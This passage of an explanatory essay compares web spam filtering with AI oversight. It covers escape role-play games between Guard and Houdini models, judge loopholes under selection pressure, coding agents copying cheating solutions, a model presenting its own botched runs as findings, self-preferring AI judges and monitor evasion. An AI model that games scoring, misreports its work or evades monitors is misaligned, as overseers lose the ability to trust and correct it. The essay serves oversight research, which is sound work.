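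| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly changed | 9.4% |

The last column refers to nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises an even stronger one. Adding steps narrows the gap in strength between each model and its supervisor, but it also adds chances to fail, because every step has to succeed.

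Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first trusted one, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Suppose also that the task gives a Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. Oversight in a single step then succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps raise this to 25%, and four raise it to 33%, the highest rate possible under these assumptions. With ten steps, the rate falls to 23%.

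The percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to current systems, because the players included models such as GPT-4o and the hidden sabotage was often obvious to people. Role-playing an escape is also very different from escaping. The finding most likely to last is that the result depends on which side gains more from greater ability, which varies by task. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis were only more likely to write sabotage that worked, and were no better at deceiving the Guard.

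Web spam provides little evidence about supervising AI systems whose output is too clever for the judge to assess. Google has more data, computers and engineers than almost any spammer, and spammers rely on cheap text and large numbers of pages. Their success mainly shows what happens when there is too much output to check. The closest case in search to output that is too clever for the judge may be a fluent article that a quality rater has to grade on an unfamiliar subject.

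### A score under pressure

Training adjusts a model to produce output that scores well, much as spammers look for pages that rank well. Both processes can find flaws in the scoring, but in training this can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

Suppose a model writes several drafts and an automated judge picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the draft's true quality plus an error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of ten drafts will have a score of about 2.2 and a quality of about 1.1. The highest-scoring of a thousand will have a score of about 4.6 and a quality of about 2.3. The gap between score and quality widens as the number of drafts grows, but the chosen draft still gets better.

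Suppose that one draft in 500 exploits a loophole that earns a score of 10 for work of average quality. The same judge would then work well in a small test but fail at scale. With ten drafts, it picks one that exploits the loophole about 2% of the time. With a thousand, it does so about 86% of the time, and the average quality of its choice falls to 0.3.

AI agents also copy tricks that have worked for others. In experiments by Sumer Vaid with 20,111 coding agents, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheating solution copied one, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026). They also copied cheats on new problems and after rejection. The 94% applies to agents that had just seen a cheat succeed, so it doesn't measure how often agents cheat without an example. The students in the ranking contests of Raifer and his colleagues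 similarly imitated winners.

This comparison seems close, and the pressure may well be greater in AI training, because a training run can score thousands of attempts in an hour, while a spammer may have to wait days to see where a new page ranks.

### Reviewers who can't keep up

Google's reviewers handle a tiny fraction of the spam its software finds. AI developers don't publish comparable figures, but tests on ordinary office work show why human review is slow.

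The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model had one attempt per task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met Epoch's standard for employees either. Hong and colleagues count a task as failed if the output falls short, because a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

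Some of those mistakes are hard to find. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the conclusions could easily have believed that finding.

Suppose an agent writes a report every ten minutes and a person needs an hour to check one. The agent writes 144 reports a day, and a reviewer working eight hours checks eight, so each agent needs 18 reviewers.

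AI can help the reviewers. Bowman and his colleagues found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people working without it. Search companies had no such help for most of the history of web spam, so AI developers may be able to get more work from each human reviewer than Google did. But even if the reviewers in the example worked three times as fast, each agent would still need six of them.

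Reviewers may also leave too much of the judgement to AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A company that pays for human judgement can get another model's output instead, possibly without knowing it.

### Judges that prefer their own work

If people can't review all of a model's output, a developer can have a second model review it, or even the same model. But a model may rate its own work too highly.

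A model may rank its own answer first because it is biased or because the answer is the best one. To separate the two, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave it. Every judge, including models whose answers rarely came first, was more favourable to its own answer than the outside judges were. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount.

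Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the bias. Hiding the models' names would hardly help either, because revealing them reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models and found that greater capability in a judge did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

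Some of this research may overstate how much models favor their own answers. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept its own wrong answer only because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using other models of similar ability as a baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, measured self-preference fell by almost 99% on average. But on a multiple-choice test called MMLU, seven of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

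The remedy depends on the cause. A judge that doesn't recognise errors needs more ability or more time, while one that favours familiar text needs replacing with a judge from another model family. Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of flawed answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of flawed answers get past both, but if they miss the same answers, 20% still do.

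The neural retrievers that favour machine-written text are similar to biased AI judges, though the retrievers' bias seems to come from their training examples. Search engines can partly correct this bias with links and clicks, which come from outside the page. An AI judge often has only the text it is judging and perhaps a record of how the other model produced it. The comparison therefore probably understates the difficulty for AI developers.

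### A developer can change the author

Google could demote the articles that Jake Ward's team copied from a competitor's sitemap, but it couldn't make the team write better ones. A developer can retrain a model that produces bad work, and can test it before release by giving it the same task a thousand times. Google usually sees a page only after somebody has published it.

If a developer retrains a model using a monitor's verdicts as the reward, the model may learn to avoid being flagged without behaving any better. Spammers similarly adapt to search filters by watching their rankings, which Google can't prevent. But a developer can avoid the problem by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to measure the results.

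Keeping a monitor independent of training takes restraint, because a good monitor is also a tempting source of training data. Google could check Panda against independent data on which sites users blocked, but it made that check less independent by using the data in its ranking.

A correction to a model reaches every copy of it, but the copies also share any flaw. Unlike spammers, who each make different mistakes, a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day. A missed flaw is therefore more harmful, but it may also be easier to find if the developer compares many outputs, as YouTube's cluster system compares channels.

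### Profits and new identities

A search filter can succeed without catching everything because spammers have to make money. In the earlier example of pages that cost five cents each, a filter that blocked 99.6% of them would make the business unprofitable, and the spammer would presumably stop making pages altogether, including the 0.4% that got through. A model has no costs to recover, so it keeps producing whatever its training has encouraged, and a monitor that blocks 99.6% of its bad output will keep letting the other 0.4% through.

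On the other hand, AI developers have a considerable advantage over Google in tracing output to its source. A model can't register a new domain as a spammer can, and its developer knows which model produced each piece of output and can keep a full record. The developer doesn't have to work out, as Google does, whether twenty sites belong to one person.

People who misuse AI systems are a different case. Somebody who wants a chatbot to write fraudulent emails stands to profit, can try many wordings and can open a new account after a ban. The record of spam filters is directly relevant here, and it shows that a ban has little effect when a new identity is easy to get.

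### When one miss is too many

Spam filters work well enough that people keep using email, even though spam makes up nearly half of all email traffic, or 160 billion messages a day, by an estimate in Issues in Science and Technology. Search engines also let some spam through, but most of it wastes only a few seconds.

How cautious a filter should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an item is bad, L the loss if the filter lets a bad item through and C the cost of blocking a good one. The filter should block the item when

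p > C / (C + L)

If a spam page wastes ten cents of a searcher's time and removing a good page costs its owner $10, the search engine should be about 99% sure a page is spam before removing it. With an AI agent that can delete a company's records, a false alarm might waste $5 of an engineer's time and a wrongful deletion might cost $5 million. The monitor should then stop any deletion with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongful.

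False alarms do less harm in AI oversight than in search because the agent can usually try again, while a wrongly demoted site may lose its income for months. A monitor can therefore be much stricter than a search filter. But a strict monitor soon stops more actions than the available reviewers can check. If an agent takes a million actions a day and the monitor stops 1% of them, people have 10,000 cases to review each day.

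If ten of those million daily actions are dangerous and the monitor catches 99% of them, it will miss about one every ten days, or 36 or 37 a year. A recall of 99% would be excellent for a spam filter, but it might be unacceptable for the monitor if each miss costs $5 million.

Such a low error rate is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million of the actions that pass are dangerous, reviewers would have to examine about three million and find no dangerous ones. It takes less work to plant known violations and count how many the monitor catches, as in the Backdoor Code game. But planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, so this test could overstate how many real ones the monitor catches.

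Engels and his colleagues compare oversight with industries that set numerical safety limits. They note that American rules require a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft and a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors. In their four games, the highest success rate for oversight was 51.7%.

Much AI output is no more dangerous than a spam page. A chatbot that writes a dull product description does little harm, and its developer can reasonably tolerate some bad descriptions, as search engines tolerate some spam. The comparison is misleading for agents that can move money, change software or delete data.

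### Work that a computer can check exactly

For a few kinds of output, a filter doesn't have to rely on signs of quality. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines, and reading it nonstop at one line a second would take 197 days.

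Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain the language and its main library certified the proof as correct one day later. They relied on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days before, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026):

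1. Is the statement correct? The library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, so Alpöge couldn't word it to suit his proof.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

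Like a spam filter, the checks were designed for the possibility that the author might cheat. They ran on an inert copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

The checks were also fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Lean's own checker went through all 175,187 modules without rejecting any, and that an independent checker accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped to write the proof. This would have been a serious conflict of interest if Claude had been asked for its opinion of the proof, but the checkers follow fixed rules no matter who starts them, and other people could repeat the runs.

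When the statement is the right one, a model can satisfy the proof checker only by producing what mathematicians wanted, a valid proof. Web pages have no equivalent check, because Google's questions about quality call for judgement and no program can derive the answers from agreed rules. Even the two specialists who classified product review sites often disagreed. People had to agree on just one short statement for the proof, but somebody has to judge each web page afresh or train a filter to imitate such judgements.

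Exact checking also has limits. As KIberblick pointed out two days after the release, nobody had yet understood the proof, and Lean cannot check whether its ideas are interesting. Computer programs are an intermediate case. Ordinary tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, while a formal proof covers every case but requires a precise description of what the program should do. Nobody has an equally precise description of what a market report or medical advice should be, so the developer has to rely on the same kind of imperfect signals as a search engine.
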